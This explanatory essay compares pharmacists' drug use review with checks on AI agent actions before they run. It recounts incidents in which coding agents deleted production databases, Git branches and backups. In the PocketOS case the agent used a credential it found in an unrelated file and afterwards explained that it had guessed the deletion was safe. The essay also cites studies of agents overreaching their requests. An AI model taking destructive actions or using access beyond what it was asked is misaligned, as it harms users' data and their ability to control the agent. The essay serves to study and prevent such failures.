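# Checking Whether an Authorized AI Agent Action Is Appropriate Before It Runs: The Pharmacist's Review as a Model

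## Why permission to act does not make an act appropriate

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by operating other software, for example to edit files, run commands, send messages or pay invoices. Whoever sets up the agent usually grants the access it needs in advance and in broad terms. An agent with permission to delete files can therefore delete the wrong file without exceeding its permission.

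Pharmacies have faced a similar problem for much longer. A properly signed prescription from a licensed doctor is a lawful order, but the dose could still harm the particular patient. The pharmacist therefore checks the prescription against what the pharmacy knows about the patient before handing over the drug. A soundness check is a review of this kind, made after permission is established and before the action takes effect. The checker is the person, program or model that carries it out.

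### Three questions about one order

The requester is whoever gives the order, either the doctor who prescribes or the person or system that instructs an agent. Any order raises three questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

An action is authorized if the requester is entitled to have that kind of thing done. A prescription for antibiotics signed by a clinic receptionist is unauthorized, even if the antibiotic is a sensible choice.

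A prescription is valid if it is complete and genuine. If the doctor leaves out the tablet's strength, the pharmacist can't fill it yet. If someone forged the signature, the doctor never ordered the drug.

An order is appropriate if it suits this case now. Even a genuine and complete prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, is inappropriate for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy.

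An action can become inappropriate between its approval and its execution, which is easy to overlook. Muro's *After ‘Allow’* gives an invented example in which an agent prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The invoice matches the purchase order, the payment account is correct, the amount is within the agent's limit, and the company's policy check returns "allow". Three minutes later, the company puts the supplier under fraud review. Two minutes after that, the queued payment comes up for execution. The original decision was reasonable, but the facts have since changed. Pharmacists face the same problem with repeat prescriptions, where a drug that suited a patient in March may be dangerous in May because she has become pregnant.

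An order can also have the opposite problem: it is exactly what the requester wants, but the requester has no authority to give it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) uses the example of a customer service agent, which serves many people with conflicting aims. If each customer's wishes determined what the agent could do, a dishonest customer could use it against the others. Permissions are meant to prevent this, and a soundness check cannot replace them.

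### From order to effect

A doctor examines a patient, chooses a drug and writes a prescription. Pharmacy staff confirm that the doctor has the right to prescribe and that the prescription is genuine and complete. The pharmacist then does the soundness check, called drug use review, by screening the prescription against the patient's record for problems with dose, interactions and the like. The pharmacy dispenses the drug only after this review, and the drug has its effect when the patient takes it.

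An agent's action starts with an instruction in ordinary language. The model works out a plan and produces a tool call, a structured command that names a tool and supplies the details, such as "delete" and the name of a file. The software around the model checks the call against permission rules that allow some commands, forbid others and send the rest to the user for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file, and users can add rules that always allow particular commands. Once a call clears the rules, the software runs it, and something outside the model changes.

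The soundness check should happen after an action clears the rules and before the command runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) builds its review of the field around this moment, because this is when a model's plan becomes an act that others can see and be harmed by. In the simplest arrangement, the user does the check by looking at an approval prompt. This check is weak in practice. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of the prompts, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. Some newer designs have a second model do the check instead.

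Checking an agent's action is harder than checking a prescription because a doctor names the drug, while a user names a goal and leaves the agent to pick the action. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe an agent as a subject that writes its own program. It selects the commands, their order and their details, and the user sees almost none of these choices. It is as if a doctor wrote "something for the infection" and left an assistant to choose the drug and dose. The pharmacist would then have to judge an order the doctor had never seen against a note that did not name the drug.

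### What access control leaves open

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what. Wei and Xiong state its classical question as "May this subject perform this operation on this object, under these conditions?" The question leaves out the task and anyone's reason for wanting the operation. In their example, a permission to send mail does not specify which mail to send.

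They also show how a sensible restriction can go unenforced. Suppose the policy is that an agent may send one summary to Alice. To allow this, someone issues the agent a credential for sending mail, and the mail server checks that the credential is valid. Every check passes, but nothing limits the agent to that summary or to Alice.

Current systems grant agents the use of tools. Wei and Xiong propose instead granting authority over effects (which data goes to whom, what changes, how much money leaves) for one task at a time, so that an agent told to write to Alice could not write to Bob as well. This would prevent many bad actions, though the proposal is a formal model and they have not measured it in deployed use. A soundness check would still be needed, because someone has to write the grant before the agent has a plan, and so before anyone knows which facts will matter. For example, a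 hospital can restrict which doctors may prescribe opioids, but no rule about doctors can account for another sedative that a patient took on the morning of the prescription.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) separates two questions that designers tend to conflate: whether an action stays within the rules, and whether it does what the user wanted. The first has a yes-or-no answer that anyone can confirm afterwards, such as whether a payment was under budget. The second can only be estimated, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can inspect the user's mind. The paper recommends that systems report the two results separately and stop describing intent as "verified". The recommendation is sound, but the argument for it proves less than it seems to. Users are often quite sure that an agent has done something they did not want, and much of what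 makes an action appropriate does not depend on anyone's mind. A checker can look up whether a database is in live use, just as a pharmacist can look up an allergy.

Developers who work with agents also seem to distinguish between permitted and appropriate actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115 more, and found that they decide on permission requests partly by whether the action fits the task. The study recommends that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do.

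### "Clean up old branches"

A case adapted from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour shows all of this in a single command. Software developers use a program called Git to keep parallel versions of their code, called branches. Some branches exist only on one developer's computer, while others, called remote branches, are on a server the whole team shares.

A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a text pattern to identify the old ones, and issued a command to delete every branch that matched.

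Suppose, as is common, that the user has permission to delete branches on the server and the agent works with the user's credentials. The delete command is then authorized. It is also valid, because the instruction really came from the user and the command is well formed and refers to branches that exist. The server therefore has no reason to refuse it.

Anthropic gives three reasons for stopping the command even though the agent had permission to run it: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. One could add that the agent had to guess what "old" meant, since a branch nobody has touched for a year may be abandoned or may hold the version a customer still runs.

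A checker would need to know whether the user meant to include the shared server, whether the branches belong to other people, and whether their contents already exist in the main version of the code. Records can settle the last two questions but not the first. The easiest way to settle that one is to ask the user, much as a pharmacist with a doubt phones the doctor. Anthropic's own checker treats anything the agent chose for itself as outside the user's consent until the user says otherwise. The extra question will briefly annoy a user who did want the forty remote branches deleted.

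### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, an agent with valid access erased two and a half years of student work from the course website DataTalks.Club. The site's owner, engineer Alexey Grigorev, gave a full account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was moving a different, smaller website to Amazon's cloud service with Claude Code's help. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment and records everything it manages in a state file. The agent had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

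He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process, and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of infrastructure. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because that would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev found the reasoning logical and let it run the command.

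The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about 24 hours later, including one table of 1,943,200 rows. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account, the clean-up would not have caused the loss without the swapped state file.

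The agent had permission for every step. The cloud credentials were valid, Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform commands, and he had read the announcement and not objected. But the "destroy" command was unsuitable because it went beyond the request, which covered only the new duplicates. It removes whatever the state file lists, and by then the file listed the production system.

A checker would have needed to know what the state file contained at that moment, that the course database was live, and the limits of what Grigorev had asked for. It would also have helped to know that deleting the database would delete its backups. All of this information was available before the command ran. Terraform can list what it is about to remove, and a live database is easy to notice in a list of supposed duplicates. Grigorev could have stopped the command but did not, because he was judging the agent's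 explanation without such a list. He now reviews every plan by hand and runs destructive commands himself.

### Four causes of a bad action

Anthropic sorts dangerous agent actions by cause. An overeager agent may try to help by going beyond what the user asked for or would approve. An agent may also misjudge how far an action reaches, for instance by mistakenly treating a shared resource as a test copy. An attacker may hijack the agent by planting instructions in a web page or file that it reads, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it had not seen this last cause in practice, but newer models have since replaced the ones it described.

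The main subject here is overeagerness and honest mistakes, since they are closest to the problems a pharmacist mostly deals with, where a well-meaning person makes a lawful order that poorly fits the case. Hijacking is more like a forged prescription, because the order isn't genuine and the remedy is largely to keep forgeries out.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable definition of overeagerness. An action is overeager if the user's prompt doesn't authorize it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. The paper calls this an authorization problem, but it uses "authorization" to mean the scope of the request, not the right to act. In one test, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is an old backup that holds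 the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

Removing the prompt's statement of what the user had consented to, with everything else unchanged, raised the rate of overeager runs in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. Few users write such statements, so the higher figure probably better reflects ordinary use, at least in scenarios built to tempt an agent.

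Newer models still overreach, mostly in small ways. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took real coding sessions, cut them off partway, and had a second model play the user for up to three more exchanges. Across 900 trials, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale of overreach, where 1 is the least concerning. About seven trials in ten scored exactly 1. When a model's own credential failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the model used the colleague's in between 1 and 6 sessions out of 100. That rate is low, but still worrying for a company that runs thousands of sessions a day.

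A single incident can also have several causes. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a firm that makes booking software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential failed to match. In an unrelated file, it found another credential, which Crane had created for managing web addresses, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request was authenticated and that the system carried it out like any other. Railway later recovered the data.

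Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the act was overeager. It was apparently also an honest mistake. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later account of its reasons is poor evidence of why it acted, but a checker placed before the deletion would not have needed that account. Anthropic's defence against all four causes is to block the action, and the reasons to block this one were that the volume held live data and the user had not asked anyone to delete it.

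## How a pharmacist screens a valid prescription and settles a doubt

The facts that made the PocketOS deletion a mistake were available before the command ran, but nothing in the process required anyone to check them. US law requires pharmacies to make this kind of check. Federal rules require a review of the patient's drug therapy before a pharmacy dispenses a medicine under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and they list the problems to look for. States have since extended similar lists to other patients.

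### The review from start to finish

Suppose a woman brings in a prescription for a new blood pressure tablet. The prescription gives the drug, strength, directions and quantity, but often not the reason for the treatment. A technician types it into the pharmacy's computer, which already holds a profile of her. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, the pharmacist must make a reasonable effort to record each Medicaid patient's name, contact details, age and gender, significant illnesses, known allergies and drug reactions, and a full list of medicines, along with any pharmacist comments. In Texas, the profile must also list everything the pharmacy has dispensed to her in the past two years, according to Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Prospective Drug Utilization Review*, the state's guide for pharmacies that bill Medicaid. The patient can decline to answer, which leaves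 the profile incomplete.

The pharmacy's software compares the new drug with this profile. The pharmacy also sends a claim to her insurer, whose computer compares the drug with others the insurer has paid for and replies within seconds. The pharmacist reads the prescription alongside the profile and any warnings, asks the patient or the doctor about anything doubtful, and then fills the prescription, arranges a change or declines to fill it.

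The pharmacist has one more opportunity at the counter, where she must offer to discuss how to take the medicine, which serious side effects to watch for, and what to do after a missed dose. A patient may mention only then that he already takes something similar. The law also allows him to decline the discussion.

### What the pharmacist has to look for

The list comes from a 1990 budget act that pharmacists call OBRA '90. The current text of the law, in the Social Security Administration's *Payment for Covered Outpatient Drugs*, requires each state to run a programme to assure that prescriptions are appropriate, medically necessary and unlikely to cause harm. None of these aims concerns whether the doctor had the right to prescribe. The federal regulation defines the problems more precisely, but the examples in the table are not part of it.

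| Problem | Federal definition, shortened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Two or more drugs of one class, with a combined daily dose that risks harm or adds cost without benefit | Ibuprofen from one doctor and naproxen from another |
| Drug-disease conflict | The disease alters the drug's effect, or the drug worsens the disease | Propranolol, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, for a patient with asthma |
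| Interaction | A clinically significant bad effect from using two or more drugs together | Lithium with certain blood pressure tablets |
| Wrong dose | A daily dose outside the range in predetermined standards | A child's dose written ten times too high |
| Wrong duration | More or fewer days of treatment than the standards recommend | Three days of an antibiotic that needs ten |
| Allergy | A significant potential for an allergic reaction | Amoxicillin for a patient allergic to penicillin |
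| Misuse | Abuse, over-use or under-use, as well as wrong dose or duration | Sleeping tablets for a month, gone in two weeks |

Under the regulation, the daily dose is the strength multiplied by the quantity dispensed, divided by the number of days the supply should last. Sixty tablets of 50 mg for 30 days come to 100 mg a day. If the technician enters 15 days by mistake, the computer will calculate 200 mg and may issue a warning about a correct prescription. Texas asks pharmacies to enter the days' supply carefully because most of the state's automatic checks depend on it.

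Over-use and under-use are both forms of misuse. The Virginia Department of Medical Assistance Services' *Drug Utilization Review Program* (2026), a manual for pharmacies, defines over-use as taking a drug in amounts or for periods that put the patient at risk, and under-use as taking too little to achieve the aim of treatment. A pharmacist can't see either directly, so the sign is usually the refill date. A patient who comes back too soon may be taking too much, and one who comes back late has probably been skipping doses.

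The pharmacist's standards come from the drug reference works and peer-reviewed medical literature named in the statute. Each state also has a board that applies the standards, and at least a third of its members must be practising doctors and at least a third practising pharmacists. The definition of duplication includes wasted money, so the list protects the insurer's budget as well as the patient.

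### Which patients the rules reach

The federal duty applies to Medicaid patients who are not in hospital. Nursing homes that follow a separate federal review procedure need not also do this one. Hawaii's Medicaid agency, Med-QUEST, says the rules took effect on 1 January 1993 and applies the review to refills as well as new prescriptions.

States quickly extended the federal duties beyond Medicaid. The Texas pharmacy board wrote them into its own rules in December 1992. *A lesson in prospective drug review* (2016), by Baker, a pharmacist and lawyer, explains that most or all states had acted by 1993 and that the rules now generally apply to all patients. Ohio's rule, *Prospective drug utilization review* (Register of Ohio, 2022), covers "any prescription" and adds conflicts with food and nutritional supplements to the problems pharmacists check for.

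Other state rules are narrower. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Prospective Drug Review and Patient Counseling*, which covers Medicaid patients, leaves misuse off the list. For one kind of drug-disease conflict, where an illness changes how the drug works, it covers only illnesses that the pharmacist knows about or could reasonably be expected to know about. The pharmacist's duty therefore depends partly on what is in the record.

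### How the software and the insurer take part

The computer's part is mostly matching. It looks up the new drug in a table of known problems and compares the result with the patient's other drugs, age and, where it has them, allergies and illnesses. Specialist companies sell these tables. CMS's *National Medicaid Fee-For-Service (FFS) FFY 2023 Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Annual Report* presents a federal survey of the Medicaid programmes in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Of these 51 programmes, 40 named First Databank as a source and 14 named Medi-Span, with some using both. An error in one company's table could affect patients across most of the country.

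The insurer's computer does its matching while the pharmacy waits for the claim to go through. In Virginia this takes 30 seconds or less, so the system sends only the most serious warnings, in an order of priority that the state's board sets (Virginia Department of Medical Assistance Services, *Pharmacy Liaison Committee and the DUR Board Activities Report*, 2025).

The *NCPDP DUR Reference Guide* from MedImpact, a company that manages drug benefits, describes three replies an insurer can send. An informational message requires no answer. A soft rejection blocks payment until the pharmacist overrides it with a set of codes. A hard rejection is a hard stop, meaning a warning that the person who receives it cannot override alone, and the pharmacy usually needs the insurer's prior approval. Even a hard rejection stops only the insurer's payment. The pharmacist still decides whether to dispense,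 and a patient with enough money could in principle pay for the drug herself.

California's Medicaid programme publishes its full scheme for screening claims in Medi-Cal Rx's *Appendix A* (2022), last updated in December 2024. A claim stops for interactions, duplicate drugs, doses above the recommended maximum, drugs unsuitable in pregnancy or for a child's age, and four or more sedating drugs at once. It also stops if the patient wants a refill before using 75% of the last supply, or 90% for opioids. The pharmacist receives only an informational message about an allergy, a conflict with a known illness, a low dose, a late refill or a drug unsuitable for an elderly patient.

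Oddly, an early refill stops the claim but an allergy doesn't, even though California ranks allergy warnings first on the pharmacist's screen. The likely reason is that an insurer knows exactly when it last paid for a drug but may know little about the patient's allergies. It makes sense to block automatically where the facts are reliable and leave the rest to someone who can talk to the patient. An early refill also costs the insurer money.

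To answer a soft rejection, the pharmacist resubmits the claim with three codes. The first repeats the problem, such as DD for a drug-drug interaction. The second gives the action taken: M0 if the pharmacist consulted the prescriber, P0 for the patient and R0 for another source. The third gives the result. In Medi-Cal Rx's *NCPDP Reject Code 88 DUR Reference Guide* (2022), 1A means "filled as is; false positive", 1C means filled with a different dose, 1G means filled with the prescriber's approval and 2A means not filled. A pharmacist who phones the doctor about an interaction and gets approval enters DD, M0 and 1G. If a claim gets several rejections, the pharmacist has to answer each one before the insurer will pay.

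These six characters make a useful record, but they don't show that a conversation took place or what anyone said in it. Texas accepts a code for "no intervention", and it lets pharmacists attach the override to the first claim, before any warning has appeared. The Washington Administrative Code (*WAC 182-530-5050*) also requires pharmacies to keep their written justification, which an inspector can check. In the federal survey, 15 programmes let pharmacists override warnings by code, 32 allow it for some types of warning and 4 do not allow it. A later section covers the separate problem of how often pharmacists dismiss warnings without much thought.

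The crude rule on refill dates sometimes reveals an error that every other step has missed. The American Pharmacists Association's *Dosing error with sildenafil oral suspension* describes a family who gave a patient 2.5 mL of a liquid medicine instead of 2.5 mg, ten times the prescribed dose. Nobody knew until the family asked for a refill too early. The patient came to no apparent harm. A pharmacist could not have caught this mistake in a review before dispensing, because the family made it at home.

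### What the pharmacist often cannot see

The computer can calculate a daily dose exactly and still be unable to tell whether it suits the patient. According to Virginia's manual, this is because the system lacks information about the patient's diagnoses, response to treatment, and liver and kidney function. The right dose of methotrexate, for example, is far higher for some cancers than for arthritis. A dose that suits someone with healthy kidneys can build up to a harmful level in someone whose kidneys are failing, and the pharmacy may never receive the blood test that shows the problem.

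Virginia's Medicaid agency has had laboratory results since 2018 through agreements with testing companies. It uses them to review prescriptions after patients have taken the drugs, and to write to doctors. Its manual for the check at the counter still lists missing kidney and liver results as an obstacle, even though the agency has some of the relevant information.

The insurer's and pharmacy's records can also miss drugs the patient got elsewhere. The insurer sees only the drugs it has paid for. Texas limits some patients to three paid prescriptions a month, so a fourth that the patient buys herself never reaches the state's system. The pharmacy knows about its own cash sales but not about prescriptions filled at another pharmacy. The insurer's message can alert it to those prescriptions. In Texas, the message includes codes for whether the conflicting drug came from the same pharmacy,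 another branch or an unrelated one, and whether the same doctor prescribed it. If the patient paid cash at a different pharmacy, neither record will show the drug.

States keep databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that every pharmacy has dispensed. Ohio requires the pharmacist to check a database report covering at least a year when, for example, a patient starts a new controlled drug or comes from outside the area. If no report is immediately available, the pharmacist must judge whether dispensing without one is in the patient's interest. In the federal survey, 24 of the 51 programmes were in states that require pharmacists to check such a database before dispensing controlled drugs to Medicaid patients.

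Some of the information a pharmacist relies on is wrong. Virginia's Medicaid programme collects no allergy data, so the pharmacist has to ask, and patients often use the word "allergy" for any bad reaction. According to the state's manual, most reported allergies to codeine and morphine are upset stomachs, and pharmacists should follow up by asking "what happened?" A rash or shortness of breath suggests a true allergy, while nausea or sleepiness is usually a side effect. Matching the prescription against the recorded allergies can't catch this mistake, because the record itself is wrong. The follow-up question takes a few seconds and can keep the patient from being denied a useful drug.

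### A dose ten times too high

Children's doses usually depend on weight, so the pharmacist has to calculate them. Patient Safety Solutions describes a case from a British hospital that shows how simple this calculation is and how easily people skip it. A child weighing 15.2 kg needed dalteparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 100 units per kilogram twice a day.

At 100 units per kilogram, the correct dose for the 15.2 kg patient was 1,520 units, which the hospital would round down to 1,500. The prescriber entered 15,000. To check the dose, a pharmacist divides it by the patient's weight and gets about 987 units per kilogram, nearly ten times the intended 100. The pharmacist can also calculate that, at 100 units per kilogram, 15,000 units would suit someone who weighs 150 kg.

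The prescriber was entitled to order the drug and the child needed it. The order then passed approval, dispensing, checking and administration, and the child received the wrong dose five times in three days. A number like 15,000 looks wrong only when compared with the child's weight, because an adult may well get that much in one injection.

The federal formula for daily dose does not include weight, so a computer can use it to catch a dose too large for anyone, but not one too large only for a particular child. To catch that, the computer needs a limit per kilogram and the child's current weight. Prescriptions often lack the weight, and a commentary in Pharmacy Times (2024) urges pharmacies to obtain and record it themselves, whether or not the doctor has supplied it.

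Two cases from Pharmacy Connection, the magazine of Ontario's pharmacy regulator, show an easier and a harder version of the same check. In the easier one, a doctor's computer produced a prescription for a six-month-old baby for 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day. The pharmacy assistant overlooked the age and prepared adult capsules. The pharmacist noticed at the final check, where capsules for a baby were clearly wrong even without a dose calculation.

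In the harder case, the prescription gave amoxicillin at 80 mg per kilogram, twice daily, for a 10 kg child with an ear infection. The assistant took this as the amount for each dose and entered 800 mg, or 16 mL of the liquid, twice a day. Pharmacy Connection warns that children's doses can be written either per dose or per day. The usual high dose of amoxicillin for an ear infection is 80 to 90 mg per kilogram per day. At 80 mg per kilogram, this child would get 800 mg a day, split into two doses of 400 mg, or 8 mL each. The assistant had used the right weight and multiplied correctly, but the result was still double the usual dose. To find the error, the pharmacist had to know what the drug was for, which this prescription stated, and look up whether references give the dose per day or per dose.

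### Lithium and a blood pressure tablet

Baker's article describes a drug interaction from an Illinois court case. Laverne DiGiovanni had taken lithium, a psychiatric drug, for almost ten years. The doctor who prescribed it then added Tenoretic for high blood pressure. Tenoretic contains a diuretic, which makes the body pass more water and salt. Diuretics of this kind also slow how fast the kidneys remove lithium, so lithium can build up to a poisonous level even if the dose stays the same.

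The pharmacist saw regular lithium refills in the patient's record and found a warning that patients on lithium generally should not take diuretics. But a doctor may have good reason to prescribe both drugs and can measure the lithium in the patient's blood. The pharmacist phoned to find out whether this doctor had considered the risk. The doctor told him to fill the prescription and promised to monitor her. The pharmacist noted the call in her file and dispensed the tablets.

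A week later, when she needed more lithium, a second pharmacist read the note and refilled the prescription without calling the doctor again. About a week after that, she fell ill and went into hospital. She later died, allegedly of lithium poisoning. When lawyers questioned the doctor, he could not remember the phone call. In 2010, an Illinois appeals court held that the pharmacy had done its duty by telling him about the interaction.

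The first pharmacist screened the prescription well. He found the problem, raised it with the doctor, who could resolve it, and recorded the answer. But the doctor's approval depended on monitoring that neither pharmacist could observe. The first could have asked the patient when she would have a blood test and warned her about the symptoms of lithium poisoning, but Baker found no sign that he discussed the risk with her. The second had a better opportunity, because by then she had been taking the combination for a week and could have said whether anyone had tested her blood. The note in the file seems to have made the question look settled.

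### Ways to settle a doubt

Sometimes the pharmacist can settle a doubt by asking the patient. An apparent interaction may be a false alarm because the patient stopped taking the old drug last month. If the patient can't settle it, the pharmacist can often do so by calling the prescriber, as with the lithium, because the doctor may know the diagnosis and the test results. Ohio's rule includes both steps, along with checking the controlled-drug database, and leaves the choice to the pharmacist's professional judgement.

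US federal rules specify what a pharmacist must look for, but the pharmacist generally needs the prescriber's consent to alter the drug or dose. Newfoundland and Labrador, in Canada, lets pharmacists make more changes themselves. Under the province's standard of practice, a pharmacist can change the form or schedule of the dose, alter the quantity or fill in missing details, but only in certain circumstances, such as when the patient's record shows what she has taken before. This saves a call to the prescriber when the record makes the intended prescription obvious. However, nobody confirms the pharmacist's reading of what the doctor intended, which is presumably why the province attaches conditions.

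Often the pharmacist should fill the prescription and warn the patient. Many interactions are manageable if she takes the two drugs at different times or knows which symptoms mean she should go back to the doctor. The pharmacist may also decide that the warning doesn't apply. Two drugs for high blood pressure, for example, can look like a duplication, but Virginia's manual notes that some patients need both. In either case the pharmacist records the reason, and Virginia's insurer denies the claim if there is no clinical reason.

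The pharmacist's last option is to refuse. Ohio forbids pharmacists from dispensing a prescription of doubtful or suspicious origin. If a prescription is genuine and only seems unwise, whether to refuse it is up to the pharmacist's judgement. Under Arizona's rules, as Baker quotes them, interpreting a prescription includes deciding whether to dispense it.

The check can also come too late to be useful. In hospitals, the Ohio Administrative Code's *Pharmacist drug utilization review* waives the pre-dispensing review for certain drugs that staff take from ward stock, if delay would harm the patient. Pharmacists must still review some emergency withdrawals within a reasonable time afterwards. A later review can't protect the patient from the first dose, but it may prevent another and will show whether staff are using the exception too freely.

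### How often pharmacists call, and how long it takes

In 2011, pharmacists at four community pharmacies in St John's, Newfoundland, recorded every call they made to a prescriber about a new prescription over 17 to 19 weeks (Phillips, Shea and colleagues, 2015, *Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists’ Clarification Calls*). They filled 18,042 new prescriptions and made 200 calls, or about one for every 90 prescriptions. The average call took 9.1 minutes.

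A nine-minute call is a long interruption in a busy shop, but averaged over all the new prescriptions, the calls took about six seconds per prescription. The arrangement is practical because the pharmacist reviews every prescription quickly and calls about only a few.

The pharmacists gave 236 reasons for their 200 calls. Of these, 92 (39%) were about whether the prescription was appropriate for the patient, most often because the dose differed from an earlier one. Another 48 were about illegible handwriting, and 47 were about missing information. The rest included out-of-stock drugs and insurance problems. So at most about one new prescription in 200 led to a call about appropriateness.

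The share of new prescriptions that prompted a call varied widely among the four pharmacies, at 3.08%, 2.44%, 0.63% and 0.56%. The pharmacy with the lowest rate filled nearly two-thirds of all the prescriptions in the study, and without it the average would be about 2.1%. One of the smaller pharmacies had almost as low a rate, so a heavy workload may not explain the difference. The pharmacies may also have served different doctors or applied different standards for what counted as doubtful. The study did not test which calls were necessary or look for errors that the pharmacists missed, so a low rate could mean good prescribing or poor checking. It also left out doubts that pharmacists resolved by asking the patient or reading the record.

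An estimated 0.66% of prescriptions that doctors had typed and printed needed a call, compared with 1.33% of handwritten ones. These figures are rough because the pharmacists guessed how many of each kind they received. Printing removed the problem of handwriting but introduced some new ones. One doctor's computer calculated a dose of 0.6134 of a tablet. A pharmacist also complained of seeing the same mistakes every three months, when doctors reprinted old prescriptions. The pharmacy had corrected the mistakes each time, but nobody had corrected the doctors' records.

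### The cost of a wrong refusal

A pharmacist who refuses a suitable drug also harms the patient, though this harm may be harder for the pharmacist to see. The insurer can see from the code for an unfilled prescription that the patient left without the drug, but not whether she got it elsewhere.

A request for an early refill can be a sign of misuse, but people also lose their tablets or go on holiday, so even a sensible rule will sometimes stop the wrong person. In the federal survey, 16 programmes let pharmacists override an early-refill warning when a prescription is lost or stolen, and 15 do so for travel. In 23 programmes, the pharmacist can override the warning only with prior approval from the insurer. Needing that approval could matter a good deal to a patient who runs out of heart medicine on a Saturday evening.

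Opioids make the problem worse, because pharmacists have to consider both whether a prescription suits the patient and whether it is a cover for drug dealing or addiction. Some pharmacies treat distance as a warning sign and refuse opioid prescriptions if the patient or the doctor is more than 50 miles away. Eric Ehlenberger, a pain doctor in Louisiana, objects to this practice in Accurate Clinic's *Letter to pharmacist regarding 50 mile policies*. He describes a patient from Baton Rouge whose local CVS refused her because his clinic was too far away, and a CVS near the clinic then refused her because her home was too far away.

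Ehlenberger is defending his own practice, and he says he prescribes more opioids than the average doctor. He doesn't say how many patients were turned away. He also cites research that links forced reductions in opioid doses to 69% more overdoses and 130% more mental health crises. Having a dose cut is not quite the same as being refused by a pharmacy, and the link doesn't prove that the reductions caused the harm. But his account of the two refusals illustrates a defect in the rule. Each store could defend its refusal by citing the distance, and neither refusal depended on the woman's treatment.

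He argues that distance mattered more before pharmacists had databases of controlled drugs, when a patient could collect the same prescription in several towns without anyone noticing. A pharmacist can now look this up. This is a good argument, but a database won't show whether a distant clinic prescribes carelessly. Distance is still a reasonable ground for asking more questions, and to answer them the pharmacist would have to call the doctor or know something about the clinic.

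A blanket distance limit, like the permission rules that govern an agent's commands, sorts requests by type before anyone considers the particular case. It is quick and consistent, and it spares the pharmacist a difficult conversation. But it also turns away patients who have an ordinary reason to travel, such as the lack of a suitable pain clinic nearby, which Ehlenberger says is true of some patients. If a pharmacy won't make an exception, he asks it to supply at least one more week of tablets so that the patient can look for another pharmacy before withdrawal begins.

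## How many prescribing errors pharmacists catch and miss

Most published figures describe actions pharmacists took that can be counted, such as phoning a doctor or turning a patient away. Far fewer describe what pharmacists missed, because usually nobody discovers an overlooked dangerous dose unless the patient falls ill and somebody traces the cause.

Three measures are easy to confuse. The intervention rate is the share of prescriptions on which a pharmacist takes some action, such as calling the prescriber. The interception rate is the share of real errors that the pharmacist stops, and the remainder is the miss rate, or false negative rate. Harm prevented is the illness, hospital time and death that patients would have suffered without the check.

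Suppose 1,000 prescriptions contain 40 errors. One pharmacist intervenes on 30 prescriptions, correcting errors in 10 and dealing with problems such as missing signatures in the other 20. A second pharmacist reviews the same prescriptions and intervenes on only 10, correcting an error each time. Their intervention rates are 3% and 1%, but both missed 30 errors. Neither rate shows how many of the 40 errors would have harmed a patient.

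### What counts as an intervention

*The Practice Guidelines for Multidose Drug Dispensing Need Revision* (Josendal, Bergmo and Granas, 2021) reports that in most studies of community pharmacies, pharmacists intervene on between 0.5% and 9% of prescriptions. Its own study found a higher rate for multidose packs, in which a machine sorts a patient's medicines into small plastic bags. Eleven Norwegian pharmacies recorded every problem for two weeks and intervened on 464 of 4,121 prescriptions, or 11.3%.

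Half of these interventions concerned formalities, mostly expired prescriptions and missing signatures, and about a fifth concerned drug shortages. Problems with the medication itself affected 3.3% of prescriptions, and more than half of these problems were missing or unclear names, strengths, doses or schedules. Pharmacists make clinically relevant interventions on less than 1% of ordinary prescriptions. So a large part of the headline rate comes from checking whether prescriptions are valid, which has little to do with whether the drug suits the patient.

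A pharmacist can also intervene and still dispense the drugs. In 54% of the formal cases, the Norwegian pharmacies sent out the drugs on an invalid prescription, probably because holding back a pack would have deprived the patient of every medicine in it.

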